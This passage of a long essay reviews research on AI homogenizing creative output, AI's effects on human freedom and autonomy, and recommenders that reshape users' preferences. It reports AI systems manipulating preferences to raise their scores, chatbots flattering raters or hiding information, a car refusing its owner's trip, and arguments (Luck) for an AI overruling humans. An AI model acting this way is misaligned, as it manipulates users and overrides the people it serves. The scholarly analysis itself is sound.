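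In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave the same answer when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request have to be. Jiang and colleagues' reference point is the similarity between randomly paired answers, 0.1 to 0.2, but most of these pairs answer different requests, so one answer might be about iPhone cases and the other about grief. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to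 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, however, so some repetition remains to be explained.

The two groups also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' metaphors formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. They found no sizeable second cluster, only a long tail of rarer comparisons, such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles. However, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of a set of answers from Jiang and colleagues. The criticism corrects the claim that there were two clusters, but the dominance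 of a single metaphor is at least as striking.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance, and time turned out to be one of the least varied. People were also comparing time to a river long before computers existed. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any people to write metaphors, so their study doesn't show whether a model repeats itself more than a crowd of people would.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) made that comparison for ideas. It pooled five datasets and found that AI ideas were less varied than human ones in all of them. The difference ranged from small to very large (0.38 to 5.54 on a scale similar to Hedges' g). The AI ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

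One of these comparisons used 1,781 human responses and 1,710 from GPT-4. This is the right comparison if the worry is that many people will stop thinking of their own ideas and all ask the same program, though it may seem unfair because one person writing 1,710 responses would repeat herself too.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released over three years and concludes that they are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks.

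There are also signs of narrowing outside the laboratory. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) examined Reddit stories, local news articles and the abstracts of computer science papers, and found that the complexity of the writing varied less in all three after language models arrived. This is a correlation, and it concerns style more than ideas. Some of the change could be welcome, if it comes from researchers who used to struggle to write in English and now get help. Still, the finding suggests that the effects seen in short experiments aren't confined to participants who were told to use AI.

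### Go after AlphaGo

The best-known evidence in the other direction comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats that move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. The move was H-creative, if anything a machine does can be, because it was new, surprising and very strong.

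In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared how professional Go players played before and after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman Go program to help judge the quality of each decision. According to Scientific American, quality had stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories.

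Players also began making novel moves, ones nobody had recorded before, more often and earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, such moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues report that novel moves afterwards became associated with better decisions, and suggest that the programs prompted players to break away from tradition and explore.

One likely reason is that trying new ideas became faster and less risky. A professional who had a strange idea in 1990 had to try it in a game he might lose, and if he lost, he might not learn whether that move was the reason. A professional today can test the idea on a program at home and see an evaluation in seconds. She still has to think of the move, or recognise its merits when the program suggests it, and she has to play the game without help.

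The study has no control group, because superhuman programs reached the whole profession at about the same time, and the paper says only that the programs "may have" had this effect. Some of the improvement is probably imitation. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, in which players made better decisions when they followed strategies suggested by AI. The first time a player uses a move she learned from a program, it is new to the record even though she didn't invent it.

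The measure of novelty also compares each move with past games, not with other players' current moves. If professionals all replaced traditional moves with similar new ones, the study would find a lot of novelty even as their styles became more alike. The study is good evidence that AI can help people do new things, but it doesn't show whether they still differ from one another.

### Why AI ideas narrow some groups and widen others

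*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people's ideas differed and found that AI increased the variety. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday things such as a tyre or a shoe. Each volunteer first saw example ideas. In one condition all the examples came from earlier participants, and in the others a few or many came from ChatGPT. New answers then became examples for later participants in the same condition, so each group built up its own pool of ideas.

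The groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than the groups that saw none, and their variety grew faster. Seeing a few AI ideas made no difference. Individual ideas were no more original, according to a program whose ratings generally match those of human judges. Ashkinaze and colleagues wrote that AI made ideas "different, not better", which is almost the reverse of Doshi and Hauser's result.

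The two experiments most likely reached different results because they compared AI with different things. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody's ideas, and each drew on their own life and reading. Ashkinaze's participants always saw other people's ideas, and without AI they borrowed from a small set of ideas that the participants had written. A suggestion from ChatGPT would replace a writer's personal material in the first experiment and add ideas from outside the group in the second. An experiment could test this by giving some writers no ideas, some an idea from another person and some an idea from a model. If the stories written with a model's idea were more alike than those written with no ideas, but less alike than those written with another person's idea, both findings would stand.

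It also matters whether everyone gets the same suggestions. In an experiment described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people with ChatGPT had more ideas each, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model proposed similar ones to different people. *Diverse AI Personas* tried to prevent this by repeating Doshi and Hauser's experiment in modified form, with ideas from a model that had taken on a range of characters. It found no significant rise in similarity. It also claims that variety increased, but that difference wasn't significant either. With only 97 writers, the experiment could easily have missed a rise in similarity as small as the one Doshi and Hauser found, although its estimates did point towards more variety.

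A Go program is rewarded for winning, so a good move is rewarded even if every professional finds it odd. A story has no such test, so the developer uses raters' opinions, which reflect their taste for the familiar. Go players also face opponents who study their games, so a trick soon stops working once everyone knows it, whereas writers in a one-hour experiment are not penalised for resembling one another.

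Readers might do so in real life. If people get tired of stories about vanished women called Elara, authors who write about something else will sell more books, and some of the lost variety may return. The experiments can't detect this, because the people who rate a story usually haven't spent a year reading similar ones. But the correction would be slow for wedding speeches, because most people who write them give only one or two. It might also fail if everyone who wants to be different asks the same model for something unusual.

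The amount of work that people leave to AI could also affect how varied the results are. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments put a person in charge and let AI make suggestions, whereas newer systems can do much of the writing themselves. It therefore treats variety as depending partly on which stage of the process a person contributes to. Someone who supplies the memory that a speech is based on may add more variety than someone who polishes the last draft, even if both spend ten minutes on it.

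Average similarity, the measure in most of these studies, also does not reflect how many people are making things. Suppose 1,000 people writing stories alone produce 500 different plots, while 10,000 people writing with a chatbot's help, including many who would never have tried without it, produce 2,000. The second collection is more repetitive, with five stories to a plot instead of two, but it has four times as many plots. A reader who can search it well would be better off with the second collection. If she relies on a recommender trained on watch time or clicks, the plots she sees will depend on what it promotes.

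## Freedom: help that leaves nothing for a person to decide

A recommender can show a reader some stories and bury others without forbidding her to read any of them. Whether this makes her less free depends on what "freedom" means, and people use the word in at least four senses. An extreme case helps to tell them apart. Suppose a program advises a woman called Ines on everything from dinner to her career. Its advice is always good, and she always follows it. It never threatens, blocks or deceives her.

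### Four things called freedom

Isaiah Berlin, who gave the best-known modern account of freedom as the absence of interference, compared a person's options to doors. She is free if other people have left all the doors open, including those she doesn't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the political philosopher Philip Pettit explains why the unwanted doors matter. If freedom only required that nobody block what a person prefers, as Thomas Hobbes thought, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Other people can interfere by removing an option, penalising it or misrepresenting it. The program does none of these things to Ines, so by this standard she is completely free.

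Freedom can also mean the range of worthwhile things a person can do. Ines probably gains freedom in this sense, because the program may find her a job in Porto she would never have heard of, or work out that she can afford a four-day week. Her habit of following its advice doesn't narrow the range, since she could still do something else.

Pettit himself defends freedom as non-domination. He argues that even if every door is open, a person isn't free if a doorkeeper could close one whenever he liked. The Romans regarded the slave of a kindly master as unfree for this reason. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes Pettit's example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband Torvald denies her nothing, but he has so much power over her that her freedom depends on his staying in a good mood.

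Whether anyone dominates Ines depends on who controls the program. If she runs it on her own laptop and can switch it off, probably nobody does. If a company runs it and could slant the advice without her noticing, the company has the power to misrepresent her options, even if it never does. *Digital Domination* (2025) similarly argues that users of existing platforms have little power over the algorithms that influence them, and that governments struggle to hold fast-moving multinational companies to account.

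The fourth meaning is autonomy, or governing one's life by one's own reasons and aims. The philosopher Carina Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own and don't come from manipulation or some other distorting influence. Agency means that she can act on them and has meaningful options. Either can be damaged without the other. For example, a propaganda feed could damage someone's authenticity, while a biased program that denies her medical care damages her agency.

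Ines has agency, but her obedience doesn't show whether her decisions are authentic. She might read the program's reasons, compare them with what she cares about, and agree every time because the reasons are good. Or she might press "accept" while watching television. Her record of decisions would look the same in both cases, so Prunkl thinks observing what users do isn't enough. She suggests asking whether they endorse their decisions after having a chance to reflect on them critically.

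That test is useful, but it may be too easy to pass. If Ines pressed "accept" all day, she could reflect for an hour, decide that the arrangement suits her and go back to watching television. Mill would still object that she wasn't using her judgment. And if the program had shaped what she wants, her approval would count for less.

### A gift of $250

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a loss that these four ideas don't capture well. Yudkowsky thinks that living by one's own strength includes steering one's own future and understanding something of how one's actions lead to results. Human helpers leave plenty of room for this because they can't foresee or arrange very much, but a far more intelligent helper might leave none.

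He sees two dangers. Help can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her. It can also seem so reliable that she stops trying, as some children do when their parents give them a $100 million trust fund.

His example of the first danger is an immensely powerful AI whose goal is for you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It knows you and your surroundings well enough to foresee that you will earn $999,750 by yourself. It gives you $250 and leaves, and you earn the rest.

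Although you seem to have made 99.975% of the money, your work made no difference to the total. If you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole $1,000,000.

Now compare an AI that gives you $1,000,000 outright and lets you keep whatever you earn as well.

| What you earn | Total with the top-up | Total with the outright gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
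| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If you earn w dollars, the top-up leaves you with $1,000,000 or w, whichever is larger, and the outright gift leaves you with $1,000,000 + w. Each extra dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total under the outright gift, but adds nothing under the top-up until you have passed a million, as with a welfare benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar the claimant earns. So if you earn $999,750, the AI that makes the outright gift interferes less with your control over your future, even though it gives you 4,000 times as much money ($1,000,000 rather than $250).

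One might object that the AI has already left, so if you stop working after it hands over the $250, you will have $250 and no million. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a sealed box alone or take it along with another box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1,000,000 in the sealed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Yudkowsky would take only the sealed box, because people who decide that way end up with the million. He likewise treats the AI's gift as depending on your decision about work, even though the gift comes first.

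Many philosophers would take both boxes, but the example can be changed so that it works for them too. Suppose the AI waits until the end of the year and tops up your earnings to a fixed total. Everyone can then agree that your work didn't change the total.

### Does it matter how the helper thinks?

A different objection is that Yudkowsky makes the value of help depend on the helper's reasoning. An AI that knew only your age and job might also hand you $250, based on average earnings. It would have given you the same amount if you were lazy, so your effort would count in full. Or an AI might give you the outright million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, and it would have brought you to that sum even if you had done nothing. To know how free you are, you need to know how the AI decided what to give you, as well as what it gave you and what you ended up with.

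Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care who cured it or how, but that in their own lives people can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. He thinks that a desire not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent is one of the complicated parts of human morality, and that a helpful AI ought to respect it.

A commenter on the post answered more simply that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, not its reasoning as such. Another comment proposed checking whether outcomes would differ in proportion to your actions. This is an improvement, partly because engineers could test it by comparing how a system treats simulated users who try hard and those who don't. It also makes the idea less strange, because non-domination likewise depends on what a doorkeeper could do, not only on what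 happened.

The example still exaggerates the loss, because it counts only money. If you spent the year building up a bakery, you have a bakery that you would not have had if you had stayed in bed. Your work would become pointless only if the AI would also have arranged the shop, the regular customers and your skill with dough. The worry therefore grows as the AI guarantees more things.

Once you know about the guarantee, you have no financial reason to earn anything short of a million. The AI could keep you working by hiding its plan, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The outright gift needs no secrecy. It may weaken your motive to work, as trust funds do, but you still have something to gain from working.

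Another remedy is to let people refuse help. Pettit points out that an offer a person can reject gives her an extra option, whereas an offer she can't reject reduces her freedom as a penalty would, even if she welcomes it. If you could refuse the $250 and any later top-up, you could at least find out how far you would get alone.

### Rules that people can plan around

Yudkowsky's own proposal comes from law. He learned that one justification for following precedent is that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict what courts will do. He had previously thought courts did it out of misplaced respect for the past. On this account, judges aren't trying to produce the best result in each case, and the results can be hard to accept. In one commenter's example, a good person drives carelessly, hits a loathsome person who was driving properly, and has to pay.

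A powerful AI might help in a similar way, by giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to use for their own ends, and otherwise leaving them alone. Yudkowsky compares such rules to gravity. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly instead of praying to it. If a godlike helper responded to individual needs, people would pray to it. The outright million is close to a rule like gravity, while the top-up adjusts to each person.

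Yudkowsky said he couldn't think of a form of help less harmful to people than this one, though he didn't claim it was the best possible. Its main drawback is that a rule without exceptions leaves some people to suffer. Suppose the AI rids the world of a list of diseases and then stops intervening. A couple whose child has an unlisted disease will beg for an exception, and it would be cruel to refuse them. But if the AI grants every deserving request, it is again deciding what happens to each person.

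The improvements that people want may also be too complicated for simple rules. Gravity acts on a child and a stone alike, but a law of nature that stopped children from drowning and still let them swim would need something to watch every pond and tell the difference. One commenter argued that the improved rules might be so complex that applying them would require intelligence. People would then be governed by an alien mind that they mistook for the laws of physics.

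One reply in the same discussion was that rules only need to be easy for humans to predict. Judges think in complicated ways, but people can predict their rulings because people think in similar ways. This helps if the AI's rulings resemble those of a sensible human judge, but much less if the AI is far more intelligent than anyone who has to predict it. Yudkowsky admits that even modern legal systems fail his test, because nobody can know all the regulations.

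### The power to change the rules

Stable rules would let people plan, but the AI that made them could presumably change them. Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this power is enough to make people unfree. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that an owner's kindness wouldn't improve a pet's status, because even a pet that can go anywhere in the house can do so only while its owner allows it.

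He relies on an earlier definition of Pettit's. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of that person's interests as she sees them. A democratic government can interfere without dominating, because citizens can challenge its decisions and eventually vote it out. But writers on superintelligence usually assume that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. It might still take account of people's interests when they argued with it, but they couldn't force it to.

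Sparrow thinks people could be free alongside a superintelligence only if it could not act against human interests, perhaps because of built-in limits on its motives. He doubts that anyone could build those limits. Fixing the machine's motives permanently would also make any mistake in them permanent. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people have a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

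Sparrow also uses Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He expects people to fail it with a superintelligence and to spend their time trying to please it, as dogs and cats do with their owners. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction about prayer, though stable rules would at least make pleading useless.

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also show that people should hope God doesn't exist. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could remove him from power. Luck thinks anyone who hopes God exists should therefore reject Sparrow's premise that we should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible.

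In Luck's main example, future humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is plainly better. He says people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while some suitable agent keeps the power to step in when that is right. He compares this power to that of parents over their children, though he grants that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

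Readers who don't hope for God can accept the conclusion about God. The alien case is more persuasive, but it concerns people who are about to harm others, and most people already accept that police may stop a murderer. The case gives the AI no reason to overrule Ines about the job in Porto. Luck also isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to hold such power. He and Sparrow agree that people would lose some freedom under a friendly superintelligence, but disagree about whether that makes its existence bad.

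### Giving decisions away

People can give up control of their decisions without anyone seizing power over them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes how this might happen even with an AI that always acts in humanity's interests. People delegate because they are tired, busy or overwhelmed, and the better the AI gets, the more they delegate. Eventually they must either decide for themselves and get worse results, or follow the AI and give up control. Krook thinks it would then become "illogical" for people to make their own decisions.

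His evidence consists of early signs. In one study he cites, 23.1% of students said they used ChatGPT to draft homework and assignments. The dating app Bumble has explored letting chatbots go on dates with each other to see whether their owners would get on. These examples show that people will hand over some decisions, but having a chatbot draft an essay gives up much less than letting it choose a career.

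Deciding for oneself is illogical only if who decides makes no difference to the result. That may be true of car insurance. But if Ines wants to choose her own husband, a system that picks a more compatible man hasn't given her a better result by her own standards. The pressure to delegate should therefore be strongest for the choices people care least about making themselves.

Krook also expects institutions to start resisting human decisions. His argument is stronger here, because people may then have to delegate even if they don't want to. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Given such figures, some people have asked whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook imagines a car that puts safety first and refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy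 Sunday night.

His other comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it judges unable to manage. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under one. But a judge imposes a conservatorship, and the car blocks a trip that its owner wants to make, so both are ordinary interference, which Berlin would have recognised, rather than voluntary surrender. Convenience turns into compulsion only when someone passes a law or writes a company policy, and people can fight either.

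Krook also claims that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. He notes that defenders of American slavery described slaves as happy, but that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, said slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Krook concludes that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy. His argument leaves out the difficult case of a person who has handed over her decisions and really is content. The claim about rewards is also too strong for small losses, since people trade some control over their days for a salary. It is more plausible for someone who permanently gives up nearly every decision.

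Green worries about the same future, and compares AI to a nanny who keeps adults in permanent infancy. He accepts that people need fire and electricity, but says that "intelligence dependency is another thing entirely". Yet people have always depended on one another's intelligence. Someone who needs an operation relies on her surgeon's judgment, and few would say this makes her a child. Green's better point is that an AI may be unable to explain what it is doing, as a human expert usually can.

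### What delegation leaves intact

In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl gives an example of delegation. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants. Nobody has forced her to ask him, or to eat what he buys, so she hasn't given up her autonomy. Prunkl thinks the same is true of delegating to software, provided the person does so voluntarily and knows what she is agreeing to.

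Prunkl also considers what happens if Sarah has no time and has to ask John. She doesn't think this makes Sarah's dependence wrong. If autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it, so what matters is whether a dependence is legitimate. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls propose that humans should choose which decisions to delegate and be able to reverse that choice, but Prunkl notes that it is unclear which humans they mean. For example, a hospital may decide to let software read its scans without its patients having made that choice.

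The shopping example is convincing for a single errand, which Sarah can do herself next week. It is less convincing for a thousand small tasks delegated over twenty years, particularly if she loses the ability to take them back. She could hand over each one voluntarily without ever deciding to let software run her life. A system could lower this risk by occasionally showing her everything she has delegated and asking if she still wants to delegate it.

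Advice can also make people freer. Prunkl notes that AI can help people think through complicated decisions and overcome their biases, which makes their choices more their own. Advice can weaken other people's power over them too. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that her landlord can't evict her without notice has less reason to fear him, and may complain about the damp in her home.

For many people, software is a minor restriction compared with poverty or illness. Pettit holds that someone who lacks the health, money or information to take an option isn't even a candidate for freedom in that choice. Ill health and poverty also leave people open to domination, as when a man has to put up with his boss because he can't afford to leave his job. A cure or a cheap course of training might free him far more than a recommender restricts him. This is a strong reason to want AI that makes medicine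 and education cheaper, but a weaker defence of a program like Ines's, since people could have the medicine without handing over their decisions.

### When non-domination and autonomy disagree

If Ines runs the program on her own laptop, knows how to switch it off and presses "accept" without reading, nobody dominates her. Pettit's theory gives no grounds for objecting to this, but Mill would object seriously. The opposite case is a superintelligence that could overrule everyone and never does. People under it might argue about politics, choose their own work and bring up their children by their own values. They would seem autonomous by Prunkl's definition, but Sparrow would call them pets because the superintelligence could still overrule them.

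The remedies also differ. Courts, rival companies and a right to move one's data elsewhere would reduce the power of whoever controls the program, but none of them would make Ines read the reasons. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) recommend that designers protect autonomy in particular kinds of work by defining an AI's role carefully and helping users reflect on their practice. A company could follow this advice and still be able to slant its program's answers.

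Protecting autonomy can even create domination. Suppose the company decides that its customers have become too passive and, without asking them, starts giving them hints instead of answers. They may think for themselves more often, but only because the company has used its control over them for their own good. If Ines turns on the hints herself and can turn them off again, Pettit would have no objection, because he doesn't think a hindrance makes a person less free if she controls it.

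## Systems that change what people want

Suppose a viewer likes documentaries, old comedies, football and the occasional opera, and is on average 60% satisfied with what her recommender finds for her. Over a few months the recommender narrows her tastes to true crime, which is plentiful and easy to predict. She is now 90% satisfied with what she watches, but with her old tastes she would have been only 40% satisfied with it.

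A company that surveyed her before and after would see a rise from 60 to 90 and think the product had improved. Any system scored on satisfying preferences can raise its score by making those preferences easier to satisfy, even if nobody plans it.

### Whose satisfaction counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has sets of states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so using it to represent what a person wants means assuming that their wants never change either.

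Carroll and colleagues' version adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores being shown them at −100, but would score it at +100 once converted. A system that adds up the scores he gives at the time of each exposure loses 100 on the first and gains 100 on each later one, so its total is positive from the third exposure onward.

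The viewer's case works in the same way. Suppose the narrowing takes three months, during which she still judges by her old tastes and scores each month at 40. After that, she scores each month at 90. Over H months the total is 90H − 150, compared with 60H if the recommender leaves her tastes alone, so narrowing gives the higher total when H is more than 5. A recommender will therefore narrow her tastes if it plans a year ahead, but not if it plans only four months ahead.

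Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states and the system can move her permanently from one to the other. If the move would raise her long-run average score above any she could reach without it, a system that maximises her scores as she goes along will make the move, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Short planning horizons cause other problems. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust over time, so only a system that optimises for long-term results has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

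The table compares the viewer's scores at each moment with three other possible standards over a year, assuming that her tastes would have stayed the same without the recommender.

| Whose judgment counts | Tastes left alone | Tastes narrowed | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | 720 | 930 | Narrows |
| Hers at the start | 720 | 480 | Leaves alone |
| Hers at the end, looking back | 720 | 1,080 | Narrows |
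| Hers as it would have been without the system | 720 | 480 | Leaves alone |

If an earlier recommender had already narrowed her tastes, judging by her starting tastes would preserve the narrow ones. A recommender that followed this rule would steer her back to them if she began to drift away. Asking her again every year might not help, because she would ask for more true crime. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought.

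The starting rule can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging by her final tastes is worse, because it gives the system no reason to respect what she wanted earlier. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has already affected them. Answers can then get high ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them. The comparison is loose, but it helps to explain why chatbots flatter people.

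The last rule in the table avoids lock-in if her tastes would have developed without the system. However, a system following this rule would not help her improve on what she would have become anyway, and somebody has to estimate what that would have been.

Carroll and colleagues examine four more rules. The first forbids a system to alter the course of a person's preferences at all, which often leaves it unable to do anything. The second has the system plan only one step ahead, and such a system will use clickbait. The third treats one set of preferences as correct, but somebody has to choose that set, and pursuing it can still change the person. The fourth, their own proposal, allows a policy only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as having no system. This would protect the viewer, because narrowing is worse by her old tastes. It would also forbid any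 improvement that one possible self disliked, so in many cases the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows exactly how each person's preferences work. This supports the conclusion, because a person's old and new selves still disagree even when the designer has perfect information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

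### Does serving people's intentions reduce their agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make a much stronger claim. By agency they mean a person's future ability to choose and reach goals that are good for her. They define an intent-aligned system as one that picks whatever action it expects people to evaluate most highly, given their goals. They argue that such a system will tend to reduce agency even if it is truthful and never seeks power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

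1. People's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which will increasingly include AI.
2. People can feel in control when they aren't.
3. A system that has to satisfy complicated human goals will find it easier to simplify the goals.
4. So it will simplify them, and people may not notice that they have lost anything.

Mitelut and colleagues argue for the first two premises in detail. On one leading theory, people feel in control of an action when its result matches what their brain predicted. This helps a woman tell whether she moved her own arm or somebody else moved it, but not where she got the idea of moving it. The paper also cites evidence that subliminal cues may create a false sense of having caused something.

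The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which the paper largely assumes. The paper claims that systems will necessarily converge on simplifying human goals, but this doesn't follow from its equations, which describe what a system would need to track to protect people's options.

Their simulations don't establish it either. In the first, a person chooses at random among four actions that pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each is worth 1 on average, so there is no reason to prefer one. A simple learning program observes the person and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, it ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. This is a real bias, but it affects only the program's recommendations.

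The later simulations let the person's values change. When the values drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four actions about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended the action it thought the person valued most and slightly raised the value of that action. This increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but one action gradually replaced the others. An AI that knew only the person's original values had a similar but weaker effect.

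Even a nudge this small can matter a good deal among larger random changes if it keeps pushing in the same direction. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value will typically have moved about 100 from where it began, because most of the steps cancel out. Ten thousand nudges of 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. But the researchers built the nudge into the simulation. The AI didn't learn to change the person's values as a way to raise its score.

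The theorem from Carroll and colleagues gives better support for the third premise, but only if the system can change what a person wants, the change makes her easier to satisfy, and the system's objective counts her later satisfaction over a long enough period. A recommender trained to keep subscribers for years might meet all three conditions, but a program that drafts one letter doesn't, because its objective doesn't depend on what the user asks for next.

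One could also object that a system that changes people's wants isn't following their intentions. Someone who asks for a good film presumably doesn't intend to have her tastes altered. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that protecting agency has to be a separate goal because safety researchers rarely treat it as part of intent. They have a point, since a company that measures her approval only after her tastes have changed won't find out that she would have objected. But this is a weakness in using approval as a proxy for intentions, and a system that really served her intentions would avoid it.

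### Education changes wants too

Suppose another woman takes an evening class in classical music. Before the class, she listens to pop radio and is 60% satisfied. Afterwards, she listens to string quartets and is 90% satisfied, though with her old tastes she would have been 40% satisfied with them. Her numbers are the same as the viewer's, but few people would say the class had harmed her.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their models. An influence that looks objectionable can look welcome when the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation. They mention education and therapy as cases where people may want a system because it will influence them. If the recommender wronged the viewer but the teacher did not wrong the student, the difference must be something the scores don't measure.

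Philosophers have several accounts of manipulation that might help separate acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing what people want. On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A music teacher who explains what to listen for in a quartet appeals to the student's reason, while a recommender that just keeps playing true crime does not. But learning to like quartets also takes a lot of repetition, and children usually come to like foods such as olives by tasting them, not by being persuaded. If every influence that bypasses reason is manipulative, then so is much of ordinary upbringing.

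On another account, manipulators trick people into mistakes, such as false beliefs or misplaced fears. This fits Bob, assuming the conspiracy theories are false. It doesn't fit the viewer very well, because the recommender needn't show her anything untrue.

A third account focuses on indifference, saying that a manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it gives the other person good reasons. This account fits the recommender best. The recommender would have narrowed the viewer's tastes just as readily if true crime had made her afraid to walk home, so long as her score went up. A decent teacher would notice that a student had come to dread music and try something else. The account also classes a bad teacher who drills a class only to earn a bonus as a manipulator, which seems right.

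Even so, an indifferent process can do people good. The recommender might have happened to teach the viewer to love opera. Whether the narrowing harmed her therefore depends on what she lost. If she still enjoys a comedy when a friend puts one on, she has lost very little. If everything except true crime now bores her, she has fewer things to enjoy and fewer people to enjoy them with. A hedonist could still call this an improvement if the extra pleasure is large enough, but Mill would not.

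Consent explains part of the difference. The music student knew the class would change her, even if she couldn't know how quartets would sound to her afterwards, whereas the viewer only asked for something to watch. But children don't consent to school. The best defence of compulsory education is that it should leave them better able to judge what they want, even if that means rejecting what their teachers valued.

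That suggests testing whether a change in what people want has left them more or less able to question it. This is more useful than asking whether they are happy with their new wants, since the narrowed viewer would probably say yes. The music student can still hear what she used to like about pop, and can now say why she prefers something else. Bob may be unable to question his conversion at all if he treats every sceptical article as part of the plot. The viewer is somewhere between them. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how her preferences change, so it can't be used to apply this test.

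### Handing value judgments to a chatbot

A chatbot can influence people's values more directly than a recommender can, because people ask it what is right. The largest study of this so far is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot they studied. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

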